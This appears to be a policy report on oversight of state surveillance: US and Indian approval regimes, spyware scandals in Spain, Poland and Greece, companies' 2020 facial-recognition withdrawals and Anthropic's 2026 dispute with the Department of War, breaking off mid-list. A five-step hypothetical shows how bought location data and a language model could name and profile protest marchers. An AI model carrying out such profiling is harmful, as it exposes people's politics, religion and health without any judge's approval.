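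The FBI can use a national security letter to make companies such as banks and phone providers hand over certain records without asking a judge. The U.S. Department of Justice (2026) told Congress that in 2025 the FBI made 7,519 such requests about 1,962 different US persons, a term that covers citizens and permanent residents, excluding requests for basic subscriber details. ODNI, the office that coordinates US intelligence, estimates in its *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) that the intelligence court's probable cause orders targeted 49 US persons that year. The letters intrude less because they obtain records and not the content of messages, but they covered about 40 times as many US persons as the court's orders did.

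Section 702, the power to collect foreigners' communications from American companies, is only partly subject to independent approval. The court approves the programme's rules once a year, including who may become a target and how agencies may search the results. It does not approve individual targets, of which there were an estimated 349,823 in 2025, up from 291,824 in 2024. Officers can also search the collection for a particular American's messages without a warrant, though FBI rules require approval inside the bureau.

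Collection continued after Congress let Section 702 expire in June. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that existing court orders stay valid until they run out, after which agencies will generally need an individual order for each target. The court reportedly approved a year of collection in March, so the programme can continue until 17 March 2027.

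*Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that some senior Democrats, including Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner, want to renew FISA Section 702 before the new Congress arrives, while Senator Ron Wyden opposes renewal without major reforms. As of 18 November, negotiators had not decided whether to attach a renewal to the annual defence bill, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Reformers have long wanted to require a warrant for searches of Americans' messages. The warrant under discussion would protect only Americans, so searches of foreigners' messages would not need a judge's approval even if Congress adopted it.

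### Buying what a warrant would otherwise have to obtain

The law on location data depends heavily on how the agency gets it. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to demand a week or more of a phone's past locations from the phone company. The case concerned data that police had compelled a company to produce, and the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it did not read the ruling as requiring a warrant for purchases. Astral Codex Ten therefore seems to overstate the ruling's reach in treating it as the main enforceable exception to the government's freedom to analyse data it has bought.

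Suppose a US agency wants to know who attended a march. It buys a month of location records that phone apps have passed to advertising companies. Each record contains a device number, a time and a place, but no name. The agency could then proceed like this:

1. It selects every device that spent at least an hour on the route during the march.
2. For each device, software works out where the phone rests at night and where it spends the working day.
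3. The agency matches the night-time address against bought marketing or property records, which gives it the names of the household. The workplace helps it choose between the people who live there.
4. It adds bought records of purchases and web browsing, and lists the other devices that regularly spend evenings in the same places.
5. A language model reads all of this together with the person's public posts, and writes a page on their friends, religion, health and likely politics.

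The first two steps don't need a language model, and removing names never gave much protection. *Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye et al., 2013) found that four points in time and space were enough to single out 95% of people in a dataset of 1.5 million phone users. The model replaces the human work in the later steps, such as reconciling messy records, reading posts and deciding what matters.

In the US, an agency can buy datasets on the open market and combine them without a judge's approval, because it never searches anyone's property or forces anyone to hand anything over. The law places few limits on combining the datasets, and the result may reveal more than a phone tap, which does require a judge's approval.

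The profile may also be wrong. If a marcher had borrowed her flatmate's phone, the model could write a fluent profile of the flatmate instead. A defence lawyer might catch the mistake in a criminal trial, but an agency that only keeps files never has to show them to anyone.

Astral Codex Ten suggests that an agency could give every citizen a "presumed loyalty" score. People outside the left and AI companies share the concern. In the Washington Examiner's *Why Anthropic is suing the Pentagon*, John Peluso, a policy analyst at a conservative group, imagines a government using AI and bought data to build a register of gun owners, which gun-rights groups consider unconstitutional. Patel (2026) says more generally in *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* that the Pentagon could use its commercial language models against Americans.

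If a developer required agencies to show independent approval, the condition would matter most for data they buy, because no statute requires an order for it and a US court may have no procedure to issue one. An agency conducting a wiretap would usually have approval already.

### Executive approval in India

India, a large democracy, lets its government authorise its own interception of calls and messages. Under rules the government issued in December 2024, the top civil servant in the national home ministry, or in a state's home department, approves the interception. A committee of other senior officials reviews the orders afterwards. In 1996 the Supreme Court ordered safeguards such as this review, but declined to require a judge's approval in advance because the statute did not provide for it.

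In 2018 an expert committee chaired by B. N. Srikrishna, a retired Supreme Court judge, reported that the national review committee met every two months and had 15,000 to 18,000 orders to review at each meeting. An eight-hour meeting would allow less than two seconds per order, so any restraint has to come from the official who signs the order.

### How often approvers say no

At first sight, the British and American figures suggest that approval does little to restrain agencies. In 2024, British commissioners refused 13 of about 7,200 applications of the kinds for which IPCO counts refusals. The American court's figures depend on which version of an application one counts.

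| Approver | Applications | Queried or changed | Refused in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK judicial commissioners, 2024 | About 7,200 | 93 sent back for clarification | 13 |
| US intelligence court, 2025, counting final applications for electronic surveillance | 250 | 8 modified | 0 |
| US intelligence court, 2025, counting applications as first proposed | 257 | 82 modified, 15 refused in part | 3 |

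The two American rows describe almost the same cases. The court's rules require the government to submit a draft at least seven days before it wants a decision. Judges and their staff raise questions, the government rewrites or withdraws the application, and the final version then passes easily. The court changed 3% of applications if changes are counted from the final version, but it changed or refused 39% if they are counted from the draft.

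Judge James Boasberg, who used to sit on the court, gave examples of such questions at a conference reported in Law360's *US judge says FISA court not rubber stamp for US intelligence agencies*. A judge might ask how the agency knows that the target, and not his wife, will use this computer, or that a contact wasn't innocent. He said judges send back about 20% of applications for changes. The published figures don't separate minor changes, such as correcting a date, from major ones, such as dropping a target, so the 39% can't all count as restraint.

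Some refusals were substantive. In January 2025 the court turned down an FBI application involving a classified surveillance technique because the bureau had not shown probable cause that a foreign power or its agent was using each place or account the bureau wanted to monitor. In February it refused a plan to use Section 702 against drug trafficking, and in April it approved a new version, according to ODNI.

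In Britain, eight of the 13 refusals concerned hacking. Commissioners approved most of the 93 applications they queried once the agency had explained or revised them. Even if the two groups did not overlap, commissioners queried or refused only about 1.5% of applications. The American figure is far higher, but it includes drafts, and British applications reach a commissioner only after a minister or chief officer has considered them.

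### Why the refusal rate settles little

A low refusal rate can come from careful applicants or from a lazy judge. Suppose two police forces each consider 100 searches, 20 of them unjustified. In the first force, lawyers who know the judge is strict drop 18 of the unjustified searches. The judge sees 82 applications and refuses the other two, a refusal rate of 2.4%. The second force's lawyers drop none, and its judge refuses two of the 100 applications, both unjustified, a rate of 2%. The rates are nearly identical, but the need for approval stopped all 20 unjustified searches in the first force and only two in the second.

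A higher refusal rate would be just as hard to interpret, since it could reflect strict judges or sloppy police work. More useful evidence would be how many requests officers dropped before applying, how many approved searches were later found to rest on false statements, and how the number of searches changed when a country introduced or removed the approval requirement. Governments rarely publish the first two figures.

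The FBI's searches for Americans in the Section 702 collection offer some evidence that internal controls can restrain an agency without independent authorisation. The bureau counted 119,383 such searches in 2022 and 7,413 in 2025, a fall of 94%, and no judge approved them individually in either year. Tighter software, training and internal sign-off seem to account for most of the fall. Congress wrote the internal approval rules into law in 2024.

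Goitein (2026), of the Brennan Center for Justice and a critic of the programme, told Congress that the FBI had failed to track all its searches, so the true number may be much higher. The FBI also reformed under pressure, as the court reviewed its compliance every year and Congress could let the whole power lapse. Its record therefore doesn't show that internal approval would work without outside oversight. The figures are still some evidence that self-authorisation can restrain an agency.

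### Approved spyware in Spain, Poland and Greece

Refusal rates don't show whether approvers had what they needed to decide. Three European scandals over surveillance of politicians are more informative, because inquiries later examined how the agencies had got their approvals. The cases came to light because something had gone wrong, so they show how approval can fail but can't show how often it does.

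In Spain, the intelligence service needs the approval of a designated Supreme Court judge before it intercepts communications. In April 2022 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, reported that someone had targeted or infected the phones of at least 65 people linked to the Catalan independence movement, mostly with Pegasus spyware. The service's director then told a closed parliamentary committee that the judge had approved surveillance of 18 people. They included Pere Aragonès, who had since become head of the Catalan government.

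Spain's ombudsman examined the court orders and found that the judge had given extensive reasons. The government later partly declassified orders on Aragonès, which show that the service accused him of secretly coordinating groups behind disruptive protests. Aragonès rejected this. The judge had therefore received a real argument, but only from the service, and had no easy way to test it. For at least 47 of the people on Citizen Lab's list, there is no public evidence of any approval.

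In April 2024 Poland's prosecutor general, Adam Bodnar, reported that agencies had used Pegasus spyware against 578 people between 2017 and 2022. One target was Krzysztof Brejza, who ran the main opposition party's campaign in the 2019 election. Courts had approved surveillance, but according to evidence from the Polish inquiries, the agencies did not disclose in their applications that they would use Pegasus. A phone tap records calls from the day it starts, while Pegasus can also copy years of stored messages and photographs and switch on the microphone. A judge who thought she was approving a phone tap had therefore allowed something much more intrusive.

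Polish procedure also encouraged judges to approve surveillance requests, because in practice they had to give written reasons only when they refused. In May 2024 the European Court of Human Rights ruled in *Pietrzak and Bychawska-Siniarska v. Poland* that the country's secret surveillance regime violated the right to privacy.

In Greece, the prosecutor who approved surveillance was posted to the intelligence service itself. The authority for communications privacy counted 15,475 national security orders in 2021, or about 42 a day, and the orders did not have to give reasons. One of them covered the phone of Nikos Androulakis, a member of the European Parliament who was about to become leader of the opposition party Pasok. Someone also tried to infect his phone with the spyware Predator. The government called the wiretap lawful but wrong, and denied having used Predator. The prosecutor had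 approved the wiretap, but no approval for the use of Predator has ever come to light.

Greece had also made its orders harder to challenge. In March 2021 parliament barred the privacy authority from telling people afterwards about national security wiretaps. The journalist Thanasis Koukakis had already asked the authority whether the state had wiretapped him. Greece's highest administrative court ruled the blanket ban unconstitutional in 2024.

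### What an approver needs

Most importantly, a judge needs the full facts, including what tool will be used, because even an honest and independent judge can approve the wrong thing. The Russian judges in *Zakharov* lacked the evidence for suspicion, and the Polish ones did not know the method. Judges need the same information about an AI search. "Phone data from the protest area" and "a file on the politics of everyone who was there" may describe the same data, but few judges would treat them alike. Even a strong overseer can have trouble getting the facts. In 2023 a British foreign secretary refused to show the Investigatory Powers Commissioner certain documents, the first time a public authority had done so, and released them only in September 2024 after a challenge.

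Independent review also depends on how much time reviewers have. The American court handled 257 proposals in 2025 and gets a week to review each draft. The Greek prosecutor would have needed to decide a case every 11 minutes, working eight hours every day of the year. AI could add to reviewers' workload, because cheaper analysis lets police make more requests. IPCO already reports rising demand for communications data, while its budget for 2025–26 fell by about 4%. It has warned that further cuts could mean fewer inspections or slower approvals.

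British commissioners can consult a Technology Advisory Panel of outside experts, who also join inspections of agencies such as MI5 and GCHQ. In 2024 the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) defined which uses of AI fall within its oversight. These include using AI to analyse data obtained under a warrant, even through a feature in ordinary office software, and IPCO's inspectors now ask about such tools. This oversight mostly happens after the fact, but it gives commissioners some idea of what agencies will do with data collected under the warrants they are asked to approve.

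Applications for secret surveillance are inherently one-sided, as the Spanish case shows. The American court can appoint outside lawyers to argue against the government when a case raises a new legal question. The first request to profile a crowd with a language model would seem to raise one.

US law normally requires a judge to have the targets of a criminal wiretap told about it within 90 days of its end. For foreign intelligence surveillance, the government has to tell people only if it intends to use the material against them in legal proceedings, and it gave such notice in six criminal cases in 2025. People who never learn that they were targets can't dispute what the agency told the judge about them. Much of the evidence in all three spyware scandals came from researchers who examined phones, but a language model analysing data that the police already hold leaves no trace on anyone's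 phone. Britain partly makes up for the lack of notice with a tribunal that hears complaints from people who can't prove that anyone watched them.

On these tests, Force B may well be more restrained than Force A if Force A's judge signs forty orders a day without knowing what the model will do, while Force B's chief must log every search for an outside inspector and tell the people concerned afterwards. A rule that required only a judge's signature would have allowed the Polish orders. If Pegasus had been an AI model, the model clause would have blocked them, because it requires the written approval to show that the judge knew what tool the police would use.

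## What happened when companies stopped selling facial recognition to police

A police force that dislikes a developer's conditions may be able to buy from a competitor. Facial recognition is a good test of this within one country. Over four days in June 2020, three large American companies backed away from selling it to police, while other suppliers kept selling it.

### Microsoft's early refusals

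Microsoft at first decided case by case whom to supply. Its president, Brad Smith, told a Washington audience that the company had turned down deals it thought might put people's rights at risk, according to the transcript in Brookings Institution's *Facial Recognition* (2018). A few months later he gave examples, which Claims Journal (2019) reported. A California law enforcement agency had wanted to scan the face of everyone its officers pulled over. Microsoft refused because the software had been trained mostly on pictures of white men and would have led officers to hold too many innocent women and members of minorities for questioning. It also refused to put facial recognition on cameras across the capital of a country that the nonprofit Freedom House rated as not free. But it supplied an American prison, because it thought the setting was limited and the software would make the prison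 safer.

In these cases the company decided whether police could use its technology. Microsoft wanted courts to make some of these decisions. Microsoft's *Facial recognition*, a blog post from December 2018, proposed a law that would let police use facial recognition for "ongoing surveillance of specified individuals" in public only with a court order, or in an emergency that threatened death or serious injury. Smith feared that without a law, careful companies would lose business to careless ones. The proposal covered only the tracking of particular people over time, so its wording would have let police match the face of everyone at a protest once without a court order.

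### The error rates

Much of the pressure on the companies came from research on errors. *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested how accurately software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese service Face++ classified faces as male or female, using 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. IBM's software misclassified 34.7% of the darker-skinned women and 0.3% of the lighter-skinned men. Microsoft's misclassified 20.8% of the darker-skinned women and none of the lighter-skinned men.

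The software in this test never had to match a face to a name, although Consumer Reports and others have described it as a test of identifying people. Later in 2018, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) did test matching, using Amazon's image analysis service, Rekognition, to compare every member of Congress with 25,000 police mugshots. Rekognition wrongly matched 28 members. Amazon objected that the ACLU had used the default setting, which accepts weaker matches than Amazon recommended for police. That is a fair criticism, but a police officer could also have left the default in place. The US government's 2019 tests were stronger evidence of unequal error rates because they covered 189 algorithms.

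The best software has improved a lot since then, but police don't always use the best software or the safest settings. In December 2025 the UK government published tests of the software British police were using to search custody photographs. The testers searched for people who were not in the database, so any match was a mistake. At a low setting, the software returned a match for 0.04% of white people, 4% of Asian people and 5.5% of black people. Police leaders had earlier told forces to use a stricter setting, which cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. They withdrew the instruction after forces complained about losing leads.

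### Three announcements in June 2020

On 25 May 2020 a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd, and protests against racism in policing spread across the US. The companies made their announcements about two weeks later.

| Company | What it stopped | What it still allowed | When it would return |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, 8 June | Marketing, selling and updating "general purpose" facial recognition | Support for existing clients | It gave no condition |
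| Amazon, 10 June | Police use of Rekognition to compare faces | Use by groups that look for missing children and trafficking victims | After a year, later "until further notice" |
| Microsoft, 11 June | Sales to US police departments | Sales to other customers | After a national law "grounded in human rights" |

IBM announced its decision in a letter to Congress, reproduced in *IBM takes a stand on race and bias*. IBM opposed using the technology for mass surveillance or racial profiling, and called for a national dialogue on "whether and how" police should use it. Axios' *IBM is exiting the face recognition business* (2020) reports that IBM had reached the decision over months, so the protests probably affected the timing of the announcement more than the decision itself.

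Amazon gave less explanation. It hoped a one-year pause would give Congress time to pass rules, but it did not say why it was acting then, as Pisani (2020) noted in *Amazon Halts Police Use Of Its Facial Recognition Technology For A Year*. Amazon also soon narrowed the pause, according to Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium*. The announcement covered "police use", but by 26 June Amazon's terms applied the pause only to police use "in connection with criminal investigations". When the year ended, Amazon extended the pause "until further notice" and, as Courthouse News reported, did not elaborate. Congress had still not passed a law and did not seem close to one, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon extends police facial recognition moratorium*.

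Microsoft had no US police customers for facial recognition when it made its pledge, so it gave up only possible future sales. Its condition for selling, a statute grounded in human rights, is the nearest precedent for a vendor tying its sales to outside rules. Unlike an authorisation condition, it would let a single statute reopen the whole market, whether or not a judge approved each search. Microsoft would also decide whether the statute was sufficiently grounded in human rights.

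A company that can start selling once a law passes also has a reason to want a law soon, even a weak one. *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police from using its facial-recognition* (Vanian, 2020) quotes an ACLU lawyer who accused Microsoft of promoting state bills that would "legitimize and expand" police use. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre describes a 2020 police reform bill that would have limited federal agencies' use of facial recognition and banned its use with body cameras. The House passed the bill, but the Senate did not. No federal law has passed since, and Microsoft's temporary refusal has now lasted more than six years.

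### Amazon's rule on independent review

AWS's terms for Rekognition come closer to requiring independent authorisation than Anthropic's or OpenAI's general rules do. Law enforcement agencies may not use the service for "sustained surveillance of a specific person" without an independent review process, "such as obtaining a court order, warrant, or other authorization", except in cases involving threats of death or serious harm. A trained person must also examine the evidence before an agency acts on a match in a way that could affect someone's civil liberties, and the agency must publicly describe how it uses facial recognition.

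Amazon told shareholders in 2022 that it had worked on stricter terms in early 2020, in consultation with police customers and civil society groups. So it was preparing to sell with conditions shortly before it stopped selling to police departments. Because of the pause, the rule on independent review now matters mainly for law enforcement agencies that are not police departments. The rule is also loosely worded, since "other authorization" could mean almost anything and the terms do not specify whom the reviewer must be independent of.

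The rule would do little to protect the marchers, because Force B could match each of their faces once without watching a specific person over time. Both the rule and the pause also apply only to criminal investigations. Read literally, they would stop a police department from using Rekognition to find a robber but let it identify peaceful marchers it didn't suspect of any crime. Amazon is very unlikely to have intended that, but a developer that copied the wording would leave the same gap.

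### How firmly the companies held to their decisions

In January 2024 the US Department of Justice disclosed that the FBI was starting to use Rekognition in a project to find nudity, weapons, explosives and "other identifying information" in images. Amazon told Computer Weekly that this did not breach its pause, because Rekognition has many features that do not compare faces. That may be right, but Amazon did not say in its published reply whether the pause covers the FBI, and the FBI declined to comment.

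Biometric Update's *AWS says it's keeping its word on cops' use of Rekognition* reports that a former employee accused Amazon, in a UK lawsuit, of selling Rekognition to British police. Amazon denies breaking its promise.

IBM's decision was narrower than it first sounded. Later in 2020, Biometric Update's *Home Office signs £7M deal with IBM to build controversial biometric database* reported that IBM would build a platform through which British police could search for matches in a national database. In June 2023 IBM won a larger contract for the Home Office's biometric matching system, worth £54.7 million according to a corrected figure in Biometric Update. The Home Office (2023) lists facial matching for law enforcement as the last of five stages.

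Wilding's *IBM promised to back off facial recognition* reports that IBM says it kept its word. The system compares a photograph with a database and cannot take in video, so IBM argues that it is neither general-purpose nor a tool for mass surveillance. But in September 2020 IBM described this kind of "one-to-many" matching as the type most likely to lead to mass surveillance and racial profiling. Its defence depends heavily on the words "general purpose", which its letter to Congress did not define.

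Microsoft has extended its refusal to newer products. In May 2024 it barred US police departments from using its Azure OpenAI Service, which supplies OpenAI's models, for facial recognition. It also barred police worldwide from using the service for live facial recognition on body or dashboard cameras to identify people in uncontrolled settings. The rules appeared about a week after Axon, the largest US maker of police body cameras, launched a tool that uses an OpenAI model to draft police reports from recordings. Axon could keep selling the tool because the ban covered only facial recognition.

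Microsoft's code of conduct for its AI services bars facial recognition "by or for a state or local police department in the United States". That wording does not cover the FBI, which is a federal agency. Another rule bars all customers from live identification or persistent tracking of a person without that person's consent. As worded, this rule has no exception for court orders, although Microsoft asked legislators in 2018 to let courts approve such tracking.

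Axon's refusal has not lasted. In 2019 it accepted its ethics board's advice not to put face matching on body cameras, because the technology was not yet reliable enough. Most of the board resigned in 2022 over a separate plan for drones armed with Tasers. In December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon cameras that compared faces with a watch list of about 7,000 people. Axon called the trial early field research. Barry Friedman, the board's former chair, told the Associated Press he worried that the company was going ahead without enough public debate, testing and expert review.

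### Who supplied the police instead

The three companies had never been the main suppliers to American police. Amazon's best-known police customer was the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, which stopped using Rekognition after the announcement. Japan's NEC, France's Idemia and America's Rank One were already selling face-matching software to law enforcement and continued to do so.

In a well-known case in January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches from a shop, though he was innocent. Software with algorithms from two of these suppliers, NEC and Rank One, had matched a blurry image from the shop's cameras to his driving licence photograph. The three companies' withdrawals would not have prevented his arrest.

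Clearview AI, a start-up that copied billions of photographs from social media and other websites, became the most controversial supplier. It said in early 2020 that more than 600 law enforcement agencies had started using its service in the previous year. In March 2023 its chief executive told the BBC that US police had used it to run nearly a million searches. These figures come from the company, and its growth began before June 2020, so the figures don't show that police switched to Clearview because Amazon stopped selling to them.

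Audits of federal agencies give a better but incomplete picture. In 2021 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that 20 of 42 federal agencies with law enforcement officers owned or used facial recognition. Six had used it on images from the protests and unrest after George Floyd's death, while the companies were withdrawing. Those six told the GAO that they had searched only for people suspected of breaking the law. Thirteen agencies did not know which outside systems their staff were using.

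A second GAO report, in 2023, counted about 60,000 searches by federal agencies between October 2019 and March 2022, before the agencies required any training. The agencies used services including Clearview and two anti-trafficking organisations, Thorn and Marinus Analytics, which Amazon had said in June 2020 could keep using Rekognition. Federal investigators may therefore have kept benefiting from Amazon's software through an intermediary, as Amazon's exception allowed.

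Immigration agents have since become major users of facial recognition. They use an app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people in the street and compare their faces with government records. In January 2026 the Department of Homeland Security named NEC as the app's supplier. Illinois and Chicago said in a lawsuit that month that the app had been used more than 100,000 times.

### The laws that passed

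States went further than Congress. By the end of 2024 about 15 of them limited police use of facial recognition in some way, and at least four now require a court's approval for some uses:

| State | Year passed | When police need a court's approval |
|---|---|---|
| Washington | 2020 | A warrant for ongoing surveillance, live identification or persistent tracking, except in emergencies |
| Massachusetts | 2020 | A court order for most searches, on a lower standard than a warrant requires |
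| Colorado | 2022 | A warrant for much the same uses as in Washington |
| Montana | 2023 | A warrant for most searches, which must concern a serious crime |

The difference between live tracking and searches matters to people in a crowd. If police filmed a march and ran one facial recognition search on the recording the next day, Washington's warrant rule would not apply, but the rules in Massachusetts and Montana would. None of these laws binds the FBI or federal immigration agents.

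These laws are hard to attribute to the withdrawals. Washington's governor signed its law on 31 March 2020, about ten weeks before IBM's letter. Microsoft influenced that law before it refused to sell to US police. The law closely resembled Microsoft's 2018 proposal, the company had lobbied for it, and the state senator who sponsored it was a Microsoft employee. In May 2019, San Francisco had also banned its police from using facial recognition, without any vendor withdrawing first.

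Massachusetts passed its law in December 2020, after the withdrawals. The legislature first approved a near-total ban, but when the governor refused to sign, it settled for requiring a court order. The law was part of a police reform bill, so the protests are a more obvious explanation for its timing than the withdrawals. Virginia barred most local police from using facial recognition in 2021, then allowed it again in 2022 under accuracy requirements and other limits, while all three companies' announcements still stood.

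### Substitution or agenda-setting

Critics argued from the start that the withdrawals would change little. Thorbecke (2020) reported in *Advocacy groups call Amazon's 1-year ban on police use of facial recognition* that some groups dismissed Amazon's pause as a "public relations stunt". When Smith announced Microsoft's own refusal, he also warned that if all responsible companies left the market to "those who are not prepared to take a stance", the country and its black citizens might not be better off.

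Others expected the companies to set the political agenda. The Next Web's *Microsoft’s pause on facial recognition sales could speed up federal rules* (2020) expressed that hope. A boycott by a technology's own makers is a striking warning, and it may have helped campaigners in state legislatures, but the federal rules did not follow.

The critics were right that police could still get the technology, but few forces had to replace a product they were using. Microsoft had no US police customers, and Amazon seems to have had only a few. The withdrawals are therefore weak evidence of what happens when a major supplier leaves, though they are better evidence that a smaller one can leave without reducing police use much.

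Smith's worry about which suppliers remain seems justified in one respect. Amazon's terms would have required a police department to train its officers, tell the public about its use and seek independent review before following someone for a long period. A department that buys from a less careful supplier may face none of those conditions. But a department that disliked Amazon's terms could have gone to that supplier anyway.

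Purchase and search records from the agencies that lost access would help to separate the two readings. If Washington County's sheriff bought a similar service and ran as many searches as before, that would be substitution. If searches fell in places with no new law, the withdrawal itself would have restrained police. To test the effect on legislation, researchers could check whether bills that had stalled before June 2020 gained votes afterwards, and whether legislators who changed their minds cited the companies. Nobody seems to have published either comparison. The Floyd protests would complicate both, because they affected companies, police and legislators at once.

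Flock Safety's decision in July 2026 to stop listening for human distress differs from the facial recognition cases. Flock was still piloting the feature and removed it for everyone. To replace it, a rival would need to install its own microphones across a city, which would be slower and more expensive than buying another face-matching program.

Besides bad publicity, Flock faced legal and political risks. Guariglia argued that in several places, listening for voices would break state eavesdropping laws. City councils, which pay for much of Flock's equipment, were already facing opposition to its licence plate readers. The journalist Sam Biddle said on The Intercept's podcast that this opposition spans "the entire political spectrum". It is unclear how much the law, customers and campaigners each influenced Flock's decision. But the case suggests that a withdrawal is more likely to last when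 the voters who elect the buyers want it.

### How the market for AI models differs

The facial recognition market was already crowded when the companies left. Smith told his Brookings audience that 45 companies had submitted algorithms to the government's latest tests in 2018. Far fewer companies can build a leading general-purpose AI model, because training one costs so much. Police and armed forces already use these models, often inside other companies' products. If a leading developer withdrew, some agencies would lose a tool they rely on, which hardly happened in 2020.

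How much police would lose if a developer refused them depends on the task. A force investigating a complicated fraud might be much worse off without the best model. But an older or open-weight model can do much of the work of profiling marchers, so the market for this task may be more like the one for facial recognition than the small number of leading developers suggests. If one developer refused, the profiling would be somewhat worse and less convenient, but it probably wouldn't stop.

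An authorisation condition has the same weakness, since a force that doesn't want to seek a judge's approval can use another model, but it would give some forces a reason to stay. Microsoft has refused to sell facial recognition to any US police department until there is a national law, even to those in Massachusetts that must already get a court order for most searches. If Microsoft had instead required a court order for each search, it could have sold to those departments in 2021, when the state's rule took effect. Departments elsewhere could have qualified by finding a judge willing to review their requests.

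## What happened when Anthropic refused its own government

The companies that stopped selling facial recognition to police in 2020 gave up little business. Anthropic had more to lose, because the US Department of War was already running Claude on classified systems. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the department use Claude for everything the law allows. The department responded by designating the company a supply chain risk, a finding that its product threatens national security. Two federal courts have since ruled on the designation, with different results.

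### From the contract to the ultimatum

Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California wrote in her August ruling that the department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Officials had not treated Anthropic's bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare as a security risk, she wrote.

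The dispute began that autumn, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform, and the department demanded "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. From 4 December, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Under Secretary Emil Michael traded draft wording by email. Amodei wrote that the limits reflected how Claude behaves, not doubts about the department's expertise. He worried, for example, that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier if it preferred one.

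By January both sides were also arguing in public. Amodei published his essay on AI and democracy. Secretary Pete Hegseth said the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars", and that month he ordered that all AI contracts include "any lawful use" wording.

The two men met on 24 February. Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, described the meeting to the court, and the government did not dispute her account. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other vendors had never raised them. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the department, the department's partners or any other agency. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the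 restrictions.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" provide the access the department wanted.

### The ban and the two designations

President Trump announced the punishment at 3:47 p.m. the next day, over an hour before the deadline, assuming both times are Washington time. He ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave agencies such as the Department of War six months to phase it out. He threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it was unhelpful in the meantime.

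A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was directing the department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would have barred an airline that flew soldiers from using Claude to answer passengers' emails.

On 2 March Michael wrote a four-page memorandum that, according to Lin, contains the government's entire rationale. He objected that Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law and had asked for an approval role in operations. He also complained that Anthropic had become "increasingly hostile" in the press and had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract and wrote, "I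 think we are very close here." On 5 March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems within 180 days (by 1 September).

Hegseth relied on two statutes, which produced two designations and two lawsuits:

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions, "or otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data, "or otherwise manipulate" it |
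| Who can exclude a supplier | The Secretary of War, from national security systems | The head of a federal agency, from that agency's information technology |
| Court that decided | Federal district court in California | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, which has exclusive power to review these exclusions |
| Result | Set aside on 27 August | Upheld 2–1 on 25 September |

Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March. On 26 March Lin temporarily blocked the president's order, Hegseth's ban on commercial activity and the § 3252 designation. The D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other designation on 8 April. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing military purchases during a war. The two rulings left Anthropic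 shut out of Pentagon contracts but free to work with other agencies, MeriTalk reported.

### Judge Lin's ruling

In August, Lin ruled that the first designation fell outside § 3252. Congress wrote that law in 2010 against covert acts such as planting malicious code, and Anthropic had stated its terms openly. Michael had argued that restrictive terms gave the company "an operational veto" and so met the definition. Lin answered that a vendor does not become a potential adversary because it "stubbornly insists on particular contracting terms".

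She also found little evidence of danger. Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation, but Anthropic has no technical means of doing so. The government's lawyers stopped defending the claim and argued instead that a future version might contain hidden changes. Lin replied that the department tests each new version and decides when to install it, so a future version was no emergency. The government also conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other opaque AI model.

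Section 3252 also requires the secretary to determine that no milder measure is reasonably available, and to tell Congress which ones he considered. In his letters to Congress, Hegseth asserted that none was available but discussed no alternatives. One obvious alternative was to end the contract and accept Amodei's offer to help with the move away from Claude. The department said that ending the contract would not stop contractors from using Claude in their work for it. Lin noted that Michael never raised that concern in his memorandum and that ordinary purchasing rules seemed able to deal with it.

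Lin held that the government had also violated the Constitution by punishing Anthropic for criticising officials, in breach of the First Amendment, and by giving the company no chance to respond first. The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity with Anthropic. Anthropic lost its separate claim that the president had exceeded his powers.

Thayer, who supports the department, agreed with Lin that national security must not become "a phrase that ends judicial review". But he complained that she gave too little weight to what the department must be able to demand from a supplier it depends on.

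The Washington Examiner reported that a week later Michael insisted Anthropic was still a designated risk. He was right about the § 4713 designation, because Lin had no power to review it.

### How the D.C. Circuit read "manipulate"

In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for himself and Judge Neomi Rao. The majority's argument runs as follows:

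1. Section 4713 covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function.
2. To manipulate something can simply mean to control it skilfully, and to deny something can mean to decline to allow it. Neither requires a bad motive.
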